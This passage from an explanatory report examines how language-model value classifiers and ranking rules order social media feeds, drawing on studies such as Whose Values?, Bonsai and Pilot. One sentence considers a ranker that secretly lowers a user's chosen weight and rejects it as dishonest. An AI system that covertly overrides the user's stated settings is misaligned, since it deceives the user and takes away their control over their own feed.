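This came to 1.07, so the model was slightly closer to the consensus than a typical person was. The test is weaker than it seems, because most values are absent from most posts and the average ratings are low. A rough calculation from the averages in *Whose Values?* suggests that a program rating every post 0 for every value would be off by only about 0.8. It would beat the model on this measure but be useless for ranking. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, on which the model again had a lower error than individual raters (1.45 compared with 1.74).

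People disagreed most about caring, where individual raters' error was 1.62 and the model's was 1.31. The model did worse than individual raters on three values: achievement, stimulation and personal security.

Average errors also don't show which values a model mistakes for each other. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models pick the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts from Schwartz's older list of ten. The models chose the reference answer 68.3% of the time and put it in their top three 89.2% of the time. In about half of their errors, they chose a value next to the reference answer in Schwartz's circle. The task is hard for people too, as two human annotators picked the same value for only 62.4% of the texts.

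Some of the errors ran mostly in one direction. The models read universalism, which concerns the welfare of everyone, as benevolence, which concerns people close to oneself, in 29.5% of cases, but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9%. A post demanding equal access to hospitals might therefore be scored as caring rather than equality, and a user who had turned up equality could miss it. The models also tended to mistake security for power, so a user who turned down power might lose posts about keeping people safe. The pattern varied a lot between models, and one read universalism as benevolence 80% of the time. A platform that switched models could therefore change what users see even if their settings stayed the same.

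### When readers disagree

Suppose five people rate a post for caring and give it 0, 0, 1, 5 and 6. The average is 2.4. A model that gives the post a 2 is close to the average, but 3 or 4 points below the ratings of the two people who saw a lot of caring in it. If one of them has asked for a more caring feed, the post will appear too low in that person's feed.

Epstein and colleagues measured how much readers disagree about which values a post expresses. They collected about 265,000 posts from the feeds of 281 American X users, then filtered them and used GPT-4o to find posts likely to express the rarer values. 1,079 people each rated 30 posts, producing 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post. Each annotation covered all 19 values. To save time, raters started with Schwartz's broad groups and looked at individual values only in the groups they had marked as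 present. Raters first completed a short training and passed a test, so their disagreement is unlikely to come only from not knowing the definitions.

For each post, the team compared two raters' rankings of the 19 values from most to least expressed. The average rank correlation was only 0.201. They then compared individual raters with the consensus and with three versions of the classifier.

| Compared with an individual's ratings | Average rank correlation |
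|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

The measure itself keeps these figures low. If two people each see only one value in a post, and each sees a different one, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures to compare methods, not to measure quality directly.

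Untrained GPT-4o did worse than another person here, but better than individual raters in the validation by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. Both the prompts and the tests differed. A model that gives everything a low score stays close to the average, whereas the correlation depends on identifying the values that stand out in a post. A feed ranker needs to order different posts correctly on the same value, which neither test measures exactly.

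Training GPT-4o further on 600 posts whose raters had agreed most produced the biggest improvement. The trained model matched individuals' ratings about as well as the average rating from eight or more other people did.

Epstein and colleagues adjusted the scores to each person using 25 extra ratings from that person. To choose what users would rate, they had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on every value, then used a statistical method to find the 25 pairs of post and value that best captured how people differed. For example, users rate how much pleasure the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects and, separately, how much novelty. For each of the 19 values, the team then trained a model that uses a person's 25 ratings and a new post's consensus scores to predict how that person would rate the post.

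The adjusted scores agreed with an individual's ratings 66% better than other people's ratings did, but most of that gain came from training on consensus ratings. Adjusting to the individual raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, or about 14%. The calibration questions also leave out several values, including power and humility. Epstein and colleagues tested the method on new posts, but the raters' other ratings had helped train it, so the gain could be smaller for a new user.

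Some of the disagreement between raters is related to their own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, power and wealth, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. In one post, a newly drafted American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw caring and dependability, while another saw a story about his success. For a user who wants more caring and less status-seeking, the first reading would move the post up and the second would move it down. A model newer than GPT-4o might follow the definitions more closely, but no single score can match both raters.

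A system might be able to recognise posts that people interpret differently. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), most of the models gave more varied answers across prompts when human coders disagreed about a text. A ranker could score each post with several prompts and give less weight to scores that vary widely, although this would take more computation and wouldn't show which interpretation the user shares.

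### Mentioning, endorsing and strengthening a value

Raters can also disagree because a value score can measure whether a post mentions a value, endorses it, or strengthens it in the reader. For example, a post might show a photo of a company owner's new yacht with the caption "Nice boat. Forty of us lost our jobs on Monday." For a user who has lowered the weight on wealth, the post's ranking would depend on which of the three the score measures.

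| What the score measures | Score for wealth | What happens to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the post mentions wealth | High | It moves down |
| Whether the post endorses wealth | Zero | The wealth setting does not affect it |
| Whether the post makes the reader value wealth more | Depends on the reader | One reader gets angry about inequality, another wants a yacht |

Researchers have scored posts for the values they mention, the values they support, and the attitudes they would promote in their audience. When Epstein and colleagues searched for posts to include, their prompt counted a value whether the post supported or opposed it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues counted only support. Jia and colleagues estimated how far a post would promote an attitude in its audience from cues in the text, such as name-calling. Their experiments measured readers' hostility after a whole feed, so they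 don't show whether any single post had the predicted effect. They also warn that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and a score for hostility could push posts expressing that anger down the feed.

The calibration questions in *Whose Values?* ask how much a post "reflects" a value. One person might think the yacht post reflects wealth because it is about wealth, and another might give it 0 because it criticises the owner. If people also read the main rating task in these two ways, some of their disagreement was about what the task meant. This would also affect the validation by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who compared those ratings with scores from a model told to count only support for a value.

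What the score should measure depends on the user. Someone tired of boasting would probably want to keep the yacht post, so the score should measure endorsement. Someone tired of hearing about money would want the post gone, so the score should measure mentions.

### What a zero can hide

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a scale on which 0 can mean either that a value is absent from a post or that the post contradicts it. A weather forecast and a post mocking a volunteer would both get 0 for caring, so raising the caring slider would never push the mockery below the forecast. Similarly, a user who turned down the tradition slider would not see more posts that argue against tradition. The team also averaged the scores of all the posts in a conversation, so if a post scores 6 for caring and a sneering reply scores 0, the reply gets 3 and could appear above a mildly caring post.

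Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, avoid this by scoring in two steps. A language model first identifies which values are present in a text, giving absent ones a separate label, then decides whether the text encourages, discourages or neutrally discusses each value present. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the model's labels agreed with human ones at about 0.62, compared with 0.81 between two people. Rakshit and colleagues built the method to check advice written by AI. Their labels don't record how strongly a text expresses a value, so a feed would need an additional scale for that.

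*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) also separates whether a value is present in a Reddit post from whether the post supports or opposes it. According to Epstein and colleagues, it found strong opposition to conformity in a forum for vegans and one for abolishing the monarchy. A scale that counts only support would have scored that opposition as zero.

### Missing context and cultural bias

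The classifier Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built scores posts without information about who wrote them. "So proud of you" might be caring from a mother and sarcastic from a rival, but it gets the same score. The team acknowledges this limit, but their validation could not show how much it matters, because the raters were judging posts from other people's feeds and often would not have known who wrote them either. Epstein and colleagues had also removed 37% of the otherwise usable posts because GPT-4o rated them too hard to understand, in some cases because they needed outside context. The removed posts likely include jokes between friends, which a working feed would still have to score.

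Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that GPT-4o may favour values that are more common in Western countries. This is difficult to check because there is no agreed correct score. Some readers may see a post about an adult son moving back in with his parents as a loss of independence, while others may see it as caring or tradition. Agreement with American raters doesn't rule out the bias, since the raters and the model could share the same assumptions. The Russian study by Chetvergov and colleagues shows that models can recognise values in another language, but it had no matching English texts, so it can't show whether they do worse in Russian.

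Among American raters, adjusting the consensus scores to individuals helped men and Republicans more than others, which suggests that the consensus scores had fit those two groups less well.

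## How weights and value scores are combined into an order

Once every post has a score for each value, the ranker has to put the posts in order. Whether a very caring post ranks above one that is only slightly caring but celebrates a great achievement depends on the user's weights and on the rule that combines them with the scores. Jahanbakhsh et al. and Kolluri et al. both use a weighted sum, like the one platforms use for engagement. Other rules can put the same posts in a different order.

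### The linear rule

The weighted sum follows from three assumptions. A post that expresses none of the values gets a total of zero. Each extra point on a value changes the total by a fixed amount, whether the score goes from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 6. That amount also stays the same whatever the post scores on other values. If w_j is the fixed amount for value j and v_j is the post's score on it, the total must be

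score = w · v = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

The user sets the weights w, the classifier supplies the scores v, and the system sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest.

Suppose a user gives Caring a weight of 1, Achievement 0.5, Pleasure −0.5, and every other value 0. The feed has four invented posts, each with value scores from 0 to 6. In A, a man thanks the friends who drove him to chemotherapy. In B, a runner announces a personal best and mentions her coach. C shows colleagues throwing a lavish party for a friend's promotion, and D is a photo of cocktails on a beach.

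| Post | Caring | Achievement | Pleasure | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 + 0 − 0.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 + 3 − 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 + 2 − 3 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 + 0 − 3 | −3 |

The order is A, B, C, D. A leads B by only 0.5 points. It scores 4 points more than B on caring, but 3 fewer on achievement and 0.5 fewer on pleasure. If the user moved the Caring slider down one step, to 0.75, A would total 3.25 and B 3.75, so B would rank first.

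A weather forecast that scored 0 on every value would total zero and rank between C and D. If a user lowers the four status-related values and changes nothing else, no post can total more than zero. Boastful posts move down, but all the posts without any boasting tie at zero, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues keep tied posts in the order X gave them. To bring caring posts to the top, the user also has to raise Caring.

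### Adding ranks instead of scores

A weighted Borda count uses only the order of the posts on each value and ignores the size of their scores. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) uses one to combine a post's relevance to a user's written request with its recency and popularity.

In this example, the system ranks the four posts on each value, with 1 as the best place. Since the user turned Pleasure down, the post with the least pleasure comes first on that value. Tied posts share the average of their places. The system then multiplies each place by the size of that value's weight, adds up the results for each post, and puts the post with the lowest total first.

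| Post | Place on Caring (× 1) | Place on Achievement (× 0.5) | Place on Pleasure (× 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.75 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| D | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

The order is again A, B, C, D. But suppose the classifier had given A a 4 for caring instead of a 5. Under the linear rule, A's total would fall to 3.5, and B would rank first with 4. Under the Borda count, the order would stay the same, because A would still have the highest caring score of the four posts.

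The two rules depend on different assumptions about the scale. The linear rule treats the drop from 5 to 4 as a full point, worth as much as two points of achievement. That makes sense only if the steps on each scale are equal and a point of caring is comparable to a point of achievement. The prompt used by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describes only the scores 0, 1 and 6 and leaves the rest to the model, so the steps may well be uneven.

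Changing the scale can also change the order. Kolluri and colleagues use the same weighted sum in Alexandria, but their classifier gives only scores of 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). If scores of 1 to 3 in the example count as weak and 4 to 6 as strong, A totals 1.5 and B totals 2, so B ranks higher even though the posts and the user's weights haven't changed.

The Borda count only needs the classifier to put posts in the right order on each value. But it counts every place equally, however large or small the gap between the posts. The result also depends on which other posts are being ranked. If C's author deletes it, A's lead over B on caring shrinks from two places to one. The totals become 3.25 for A and 3 for B, so B moves to the top. Under the linear rule, deleting C could not change the order of A and B, because the rule scores each post separately.

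The equal steps in points between places are also a choice. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) describes an alternative that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, which makes coming first on a value much more important.

Ties are a bigger problem in real feeds, where most posts score 0 on any given value. Breaking those ties arbitrarily would give hundreds of posts different places for no reason. *RankMerging* (2014), which uses Borda's method to predict links in social networks, instead treats all unranked items as equal and places them below the ranked ones. Doing the same with posts that score 0 would be fairer, but it would create a large gap between them and the other posts. Suppose 20 posts out of 270 express some caring. The least caring of them is in 20th place, while the other 250 share an average place of 145.5.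 A slightly caring post can then rank over 125 places above one that isn't caring at all, while an extremely caring post ranks at most 19 places higher still.

### Strict lists, filters and quotas

Both rules let a high score on one value make up for a low score on another, which a user may not want. With a strict priority list, the system orders posts by the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. If Caring comes first, Achievement second and low Pleasure third, the order becomes A, C, B, D. B's perfect score on Achievement can't make up for being two points behind C on Caring.

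Jahanbakhsh and colleagues considered a strict list but rejected it, citing Schwartz's argument that the trade-offs among all of a person's values represent that person better than the top few alone. A weighted sum can produce the same order as a strict list if the weights are far enough apart. For three values scored from 0 to 6, weights of 49, 7 and −1 would work, because one point on the first value would outweigh any possible difference on the other two. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders don't allow weights this far apart, since the largest setting is only four times the smallest one above zero. Alexandria's sliders run from 0.1 to 1 and its scores only go up to 2, so weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1 would produce a strict list of three values.

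A hard filter removes posts completely, whatever their other scores. If the user excludes every post that scores 5 or more for pleasure, C and D are removed, leaving only A and B, even though C also has caring and achievement scores. BONSAI drops any post that its model scores as "never show". Filters are useful for content a person can't stand, but they are sensitive to classifier errors. The model in the Schwartz experiments was off by about one point on average, so scoring errors would determine whether many posts near a cutoff stay or go. In a weighted sum, the same error with a weight of 0.5 would shift a post's total by only half a point.

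A minimum quota applies to the feed as a whole. For example, the user might ask for the first two posts to score at least 3 on caring. The system would fill those two places with the highest-scoring posts that qualify, then order the rest as usual. This gives A, C, B, D, the same order as the strict list. Further down a longer feed, the two orders would differ because the strict list would keep putting caring first, while the quota would have no further effect. A quota can also be impossible to meet. Only A and C score at least 3 on caring, so a quota of three such posts would force the system to find more candidates or drop the request.

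| Rule | Order with A's Caring at 5 | Order with A's Caring at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Weighted Borda count | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Strict priority list | A, C, B, D | A, C, B, D |
| Filter on Pleasure, then weighted sum | A, B | B, A |
| Caring quota for the first two places, then weighted sum | A, C, B, D | A, C, B, D |

A system can combine these rules, using a filter for the few things the user never wants to see, a quota for the overall mix and a weighted sum for everything else.

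### Why a slider at 0.5 need not mean half as important

In a weighted sum, a weight of 0.5 means that each point on the value counts half as much as a point on a value weighted at 1. The user may have meant something else, such as wanting to see half as many posts about achievement as about caring, but a weighted sum doesn't divide places in the feed that way. If achievement is weighted at 0.5 and caring at 1, a post that expresses only achievement can total at most 3. Twenty posts that score 4 or more on caring and nothing on the other values would all rank above it, so no post that expresses only achievement would appear in the first twenty places.

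The effect of a weight also depends on how much the scores vary. If every post in a feed scored 2 for caring, the Caring slider would have no effect on the order. As a rough guide, a value's influence on the order is the size of its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 for caring scores and 2 for pleasure scores. With weights of 1 for caring and −0.5 for pleasure, caring has an influence of 0.8 and pleasure has an influence of 1, so pleasure affects the order more even though its weight is half as large.

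Differences like this are likely in practice. Stimulation and hedonism appeared most often across the 212,663 posts that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues scored in their second experiment, so two sliders at the same setting could have very different effects.

One solution is to rescale the scores before adding them. *Know When to Fuse* (2024), a study of legal search, describes several common methods. Min-max scaling maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. Z-score scaling subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. A third method uses percentiles.

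Rescaling creates its own problems. In the example where A scores 4 for caring, min-max scaling puts A back in first place, with 0.92 to B's 0.75, because A's 4 is now the highest caring score and becomes a 1. If the most caring post in the feed scored only 1, it would also get the maximum rescaled score, and the user would see a barely caring post at the top.

Search engines face a similar choice when they combine results from two methods. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) concludes that adding scores works better when the scores can be put on a comparable scale and one method is reliably stronger, and that adding ranks is safer when the scores can't be compared. The evidence comes from document search, where both methods estimate relevance. Scores for caring and achievement measure different things, so the advice about comparable scales applies to feeds more easily than the advice about a stronger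 method.

Using ranks doesn't entirely remove the problem of spread. In BONSAI's published pseudocode, posts that the filter excludes drop out of the relevance ranking but still take up places in the recency and popularity rankings. If 100 out of 1,000 posts pass the filter, their relevance ranks run from 1 to 100, while their recency ranks can run from 1 to 1,000. With equal weights, recency could easily affect the feed much more than relevance.

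Adding up the scores also counts related values more than once. An example post in the prompt used by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, about a White House initiative on women's health research, scores 5 for responsibility, 4 for caring, 5 for equality and 3 for tolerance. If a user sets the weights for all four values to 1, the post's total is 17. If the user also sets tradition to 1, a post that expresses only tradition can total at most 6, even if the user considers tradition as important as "helping people" as a whole.

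Alexandria reduces this problem by merging closely correlated values, but pairs with correlations just below the 0.6 threshold stay separate. If the scores for two values have the same spread and a correlation of 0.59, raising both sliders to 1 affects the ranking about as much as a single slider at 1.8 would. Someone who raises "Wisdom", "Knowledgeable People" and "Knowledge, informativeness" together may give informative posts much more weight than they intended.

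For a similar reason, sums favour posts that express many values. Suppose a user sets ten sliders to 0.5. A post that expresses all ten values weakly, scoring 2 on each, totals 10, while a post that expresses only one, with the maximum score of 6, totals 3. A long, vaguely inspiring post about teamwork, success, family and nature would rank above a moving account of a friend's kindness.

The experiments show signs of this. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured how strongly each value appeared in a feed by adding up its scores, with lower posts counting for less. Among participants who could adjust all 19 sliders, value strength rose overall in all four of Schwartz's groups after re-ranking, because the method promoted posts that expressed more values. The users' choices still made a difference, since self-transcendence rose by 4.47 on average and self-enhancement by 1.27. Dividing each post's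 total by the number of values it expresses would remove the advantage for posts with more values, but a caring post would then drop if it also expressed a little humility.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

The arithmetic shows why sliders can't express a condition such as "caring, but only in political posts". The user would like a caring political post to beat an uncaring one, but doesn't mind how caring a post about football is. The system could add a score p, which is 1 for political posts and 0 for others, and give it a weight:

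score = w_c · caring + w_p · p

Raising a post's caring score from 0 to 6 adds 6w_c to its total, whether the post is about politics or football. A positive w_c therefore raises caring posts on both topics, and if w_c is zero, caring doesn't affect the total for either. Changing w_p only moves all political posts up or down together.

The solution is to multiply the two scores:

score = w · (caring × p)

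A caring political post now gets 6w and a caring football post gets 0. The final step is still a weighted sum, but it needs a separate score for "caring in political posts", defined in advance. Covering 19 values across ten topics would take 190 such scores, far too many for a page of sliders.

A single weight per value also can't express preferences about combinations of values. Someone might like posts about achievements that help other people and dislike posts about other achievements. A weight for achievement has to be positive or negative, so it either moves boasts up the feed or moves a nurse's story about passing an exam down. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting users combine values with "and" and "or", or using rules that depend on context. They warn that more complex rules would be harder to interpret and oversee, and they chose the weighted sum partly because it is easier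 to understand.

The weighted sum also scores each post independently of the rest of the feed. The tenth post about a neighbour's kindness gets as much credit as the first, although the user may be tired of such posts. A limit on similar posts, or a score that shrinks with repetition, would have to be applied after the sum is calculated.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

Even if a weighted sum is good enough, users may not know what weights to choose. Metric elicitation works out the weights from comparisons users make instead. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* for people choosing between programs that give yes-or-no answers. A doctor, for example, may not know exactly how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, but she can say whether she would rather use a test that catches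 more cancers or one that raises fewer false alarms.

The four posts show how comparisons reveal weights. Ignoring pleasure for simplicity, let c be the weight on caring and a the weight on achievement. If the user prefers A to B, then 5c > c + 6a, so c must be more than 1.5 times a. The system could then offer a choice between a post that scores 3 for caring and one that scores 6 for achievement, with both scoring 0 on every other value. If the user picks the second, then 3c < 6a, so c is less than twice a. Together, the two answers put the ratio of c to a between 1.5 and 2.

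Hiranandani and colleagues turned this into a systematic search for two weights. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so they represent it as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The algorithm divides that range into four equal parts and finds the best available classifier for each of the five angles bounding those parts. The person then compares each of the four pairs of neighbouring classifiers, and the algorithm uses the answers to halve the range. This works because the person's satisfaction rises to a single peak along the range and then falls.

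The search takes seven rounds, or 28 questions, to reach a precision of 0.02 radians (about one degree). In eight simulated cases at that precision, no estimated weight was off by more than 0.01. Halving the error takes one more round, and the team proved that no other method could improve much on that rate.

Using the method for feeds would be harder. The experiments used simulated answers, and the algorithm finds only two weights. The weights for Schwartz's 19 values have 18 independent ratios, and finding them one at a time, at 28 questions each, would take 504 questions. A better algorithm might need fewer, but answering them would still be a lot of work for someone who only wants a better feed.

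The method also assumes that people give wrong answers only when the two options are almost equally good. If a user strongly preferred a feed because of a single funny post, the algorithm would treat that choice as reliable evidence about the user's values.

A small set of posts also limits how much the system can learn. In the original example, with Achievement at 0.5 and Pleasure at −0.5, any caring weight between 0.875 and 2 gives the order A, B, C, D. The user can't show a preference between two weights that produce the same feed. The choice between them matters only when new posts arrive that they would order differently.

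### Noisy signals and how creators respond

In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) study the weights platforms put on behaviours such as likes and clicks. They ask which weights are most likely to give the higher rank to the item a user would value more on reflection. Platform employees usually choose these weights, using experiments, surveys and their own judgement.

The model has one user and two creators. Each creator has one item, one of which is better for the user. Each behaviour has three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the behaviour is on the better item than on the other. Noise is how much the platform's predictions of the behaviour vary by chance. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to increase the behaviour artificially, for instance with a clickbait headline.

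For the user, the best weight on behaviour j is proportional to

value-faithfulness of j / variance of the predictions of j

Suppose sharing has a value-faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 4, while liking has a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 1. The formula gives sharing a weight of 0.1 and liking a weight of 0.2. Liking should get twice the weight, although it is half as good a sign of what the user values, because the platform can predict it much more accurately.

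The same reasoning suggests giving less weight to values that the classifier scores badly, since those scores put more posts in the wrong place. But in the model by Milli and colleagues, every behaviour is evidence of one hidden quality, how much the user values the item, whereas users set sliders to state what they want. If a ranker secretly halved someone's weight on caring because caring is hard to score, the feed might contain fewer mistakes but would no longer follow the user's instruction. Telling users that a value is hard to score and letting them decide how much weight to give it would be more honest.

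Milli and colleagues tested their formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed that a user valued a link, and used each other reaction's correlation with "love" to measure its faithfulness. Then they ranked links from 2017 with three sets of weights: their own, a set that ignored noise, and the ones Facebook used at the time. Their weights produced the most user value by this measure. With their weights, the top-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality websites, although the formula wasn't designed to achieve either.

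The test supports taking noise into account, but its measure of value is crude, since people may love a post but, on reflection, not want more like it. The ranking also estimated how people would react each month from that month's actual reactions, which a real platform wouldn't have in advance. The test didn't measure how creators would respond to the new weights.

Creators respond to weights. According to leaked Facebook documents quoted by Milli and colleagues, political parties in the EU felt that a change to the algorithm had forced them to post more negative content. In the model, creators put more effort into behaviours that have a high weight and are easy to manipulate. Both creators make the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and the better item is just as likely to come first as before. The user loses nothing, but the creators' effort is wasted. The best weights for creators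 therefore favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate, while the best weights for the user don't depend on how easy a behaviour is to manipulate.

That result assumes that raising a score is equally hard for all creators, and that their effort makes the item no better or worse for the user. Neither assumption is likely to hold if platforms start rewarding caring. A company could pay someone to write warm posts about its staff and test which phrases get the highest caring scores, but a man thanking his friends for driving him to chemotherapy probably wouldn't do the same. Their efforts would not cancel out, and the company's posts could move above his.

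## How a written request becomes a ranked feed

Users who can't turn a wish into slider settings could write it down instead. Even a conditional wish, such as "caring posts, but only when the subject is politics", takes one short sentence. A language model can read that sentence and judge whether a post fits it. The user no longer has to choose values or weights, but the model makes many of those choices instead, and the user may see only some of them.

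Bonsai, the feed builder that El Malki and colleagues made for Bluesky, turns a user's request, such as "thoughtful disagreement, less outrage", into a feed in four stages: planning, sourcing, curating and ranking.

### Planning and sourcing

In the planning stage, GPT-4o drafts a set of sources, a list of things to include and a list of things to limit. Each item to include gets the label "strongly prefer" or "prefer", and each item to limit gets "show less often" or "never show". For this request, the draft might prefer "respectful debates between people who disagree" and show "angry or inflammatory posts" less often. The user can edit all of this before Bonsai builds the feed.

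By this point, the model has interpreted disagreement as debate, which could leave out a post by a scientist explaining why she changed her mind. It has also treated outrage as a matter of tone and set how strongly each preference applies. A user in a hurry may accept the draft because it sounds close enough.

To find sources, the model reduces the request to five to eight single words, which Bonsai matches against the titles and descriptions of 1,277 feeds, 205 starter packs (curated sets of accounts) and 300 lists. The model is instructed to start with the most obvious words, which works well for someone who wants posts about cats and dogs. For this request, the words might include "thoughtful", "disagreement" and "debate". They might also include "outrage", because the instructions don't exclude things the user wants less of. The search could easily return feeds about election debates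 and miss a good argument about housing in a feed called "Urban Planning".

In the sourcing stage, Bonsai collects up to 100 posts from each source from the past 96 hours, then checks for new posts every 30 minutes. The model interprets little at this stage, but the sources it chose earlier limit which posts can appear.

*CTRL-Rec* describes a way to match a written request against a whole film catalogue without asking a large language model about each film. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) had a language model score how well films matched simulated requests, then trained a faster model on 220,000 of these examples to imitate the scores. The faster model converts a new request into a list of numbers and compares it with lists prepared in advance for every film.

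In a test, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd rated how easily they could express their preferences at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 when they had only genre and decade filters. They did not report significantly more effort. Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on films, and it doesn't handle requests about a whole feed, such as making half the posts one kind and half another.

### Curating and ranking

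In the curating stage, GPT-4o reads each post's text and images and scores the post from 0 to 10 against the user's two lists.

| The user's preference | Score |
|---|---|
| Strongly prefer | 8–10 |
| Prefer | 5–7 |
| Not mentioned | 3–4 |
| Show less often | 1–2 |
| Never show | 0, and Bonsai removes the post |

The prompt El Malki and colleagues published differs slightly from this scale. It starts the "prefer" range at 4 and instructs the model to leave out most "show less often" posts unless they are especially relevant or good.

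Four invented posts show how much the model still has to decide.

| Post | Possible score | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Two economists argue about rent control and each concedes a point | 9 | Whether the argument is thoughtful |
| A calm essay explains why outrage spreads online | 9 or 1 | Whether a post about outrage counts as outrage |
| A nurse writes angrily about a hospital that turned a patient away | 6 or 1 | Whether justified anger counts as outrage |
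| A baker shares a photo of fresh bread | 3 | Whether an unrelated post belongs in the feed |

If the user changed the limit on outrage to "never show", the essay would probably disappear. The prompt instructs the model to exclude any post that relates at all to a "never show" topic, so mentioning outrage could be enough.

The bread photo would probably stay in the feed because of an instruction the user did not write. The scoring prompt states that the user wants a diverse feed and instructs the model to include neutral posts liberally, partly to prevent echo chambers. If the model is unsure about a neutral post, it should score the post a 3. Some users would welcome the variety, but someone who wanted only good arguments would have to work out why neutral posts kept appearing.

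In the ranking stage, the user chooses a preset called "Focused", "Fresh", "Balanced" or "Trending", which sets how much relevance, recency and popularity matter in Bonsai's weighted Borda count. Bonsai calculates popularity from other people's engagement:

popularity = likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies

Suppose the nurse's angry post got a 1 for relevance but has 200 likes, 50 reposts and 300 replies, for a popularity of 950. The economists' exchange has 100 likes, 10 reposts and 20 replies, for a popularity of 170. Under "Trending", the nurse's post could rank higher, even though the model correctly recorded that the user wanted less of that kind of content.

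### What happened when people used Bonsai

El Malki and colleagues asked 15 Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, to try the system in the summer of 2025. The participants used it for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to filter out or reduce some kind of content. One participant asked for a feed that would "avoid outrage-farming content".

To check the results, seven annotators each compared 60 posts with the users' written instructions. The posts came from 14 randomly selected feeds. The annotators judged 26% of posts perfectly relevant and another 44% relevant. They judged 16% irrelevant and said Bonsai should have excluded 7%. At that rate, a feed of 35 posts would contain two or three that the user had asked not to see.

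These figures measure how well Bonsai followed what people wrote. They don't measure whether people had written what they meant, or how many good posts the system missed. The team also didn't have annotators rate an ordinary Bluesky feed for comparison.

Participants generally found it easy to make a first feed. Four put significant effort into improving theirs and felt it was worthwhile. One of them, a college basketball fan, spent an extra five minutes adding particular accounts and said this made the feed much sharper. Five others were satisfied after minimal edits. The other six found that their first feed fell short and either stopped using it or made another.

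One of those six had asked for more posts from local people. Bonsai had no data on people's locations, but it accepted the request and suggested content anyway. With sliders, the user would have seen that there was no location setting. A text box accepts any request, so the system has to notify users when it can't carry one out.

Some participants also struggled to write down what they wanted. One tried to get a feed that matched their sense of humour and found this "pretty hard to do". Another wanted fewer posts recommending tools but couldn't define such posts, since they weren't quite advertisements. A third wanted to see less about a political conflict to protect their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it.

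Participants enjoyed having a feed that followed their stated wishes rather than their behaviour. One liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that the feed would show more of the same. But another missed having a feed that learned from what they did, and said they wanted more control while continuing "to be lazy". The group was too small and too academic to show how common these reactions would be among social media users.

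### Controls inside the feed

Pilot, another system for Bluesky, puts the controls inside the feed, whereas Bonsai's users had to leave Bluesky to change their settings. *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes how Pilot's users choose sources, filter posts by keyword or author, and give certain words or authors more weight. They can also click a highlighted word in a post to change its weight while they browse.

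Pilot doesn't interpret written requests. If a user gives "HCI" (human-computer interaction) a weight of 4, every post containing those letters gets 4 extra points. When a user sorts by priority, the system uses this formula:

priority = −log(2 + age in hours) + the user's weights

While the controls are open, Pilot shows how it calculated each post's priority, so users can check why a post moved. Choosing a weight is harder, because few users would guess its effect from the number. If the formula uses natural logarithms, a weight of 4 ranks a post from about four and a half days ago level with a new post that has no extra weight.

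Choi and Chandrasekharan tested Pilot with seven people in sessions of about an hour. All seven said they felt more in control, and several liked seeing the feed change immediately. Two struggled to decide how much to change the priorities, while others tried weights as high as 10,000. Most participants were confident with programming, and nobody used the system beyond the session, so the study provides little evidence about whether ordinary users would keep adjusting their feeds.

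Participants also had trouble finding the right keywords. One saw too many political posts but couldn't find words that would reduce them, so she lowered the priority of their authors. A request for less outrage would be even harder to express in keywords, because angry people rarely use the word "outrage" and a calm essay about outrage would use it many times. Pilot's rules are easier to check than Bonsai's judgements, but they can't capture a quality that doesn't depend on particular words.

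### What users leave out

A language model can identify outrage from a description, without keywords, but users often don't describe what they want in enough detail. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "articulation gap". People can say they want funny posts or reliable news without having decided how much sarcasm they like or whether a news post needs a link to its source.

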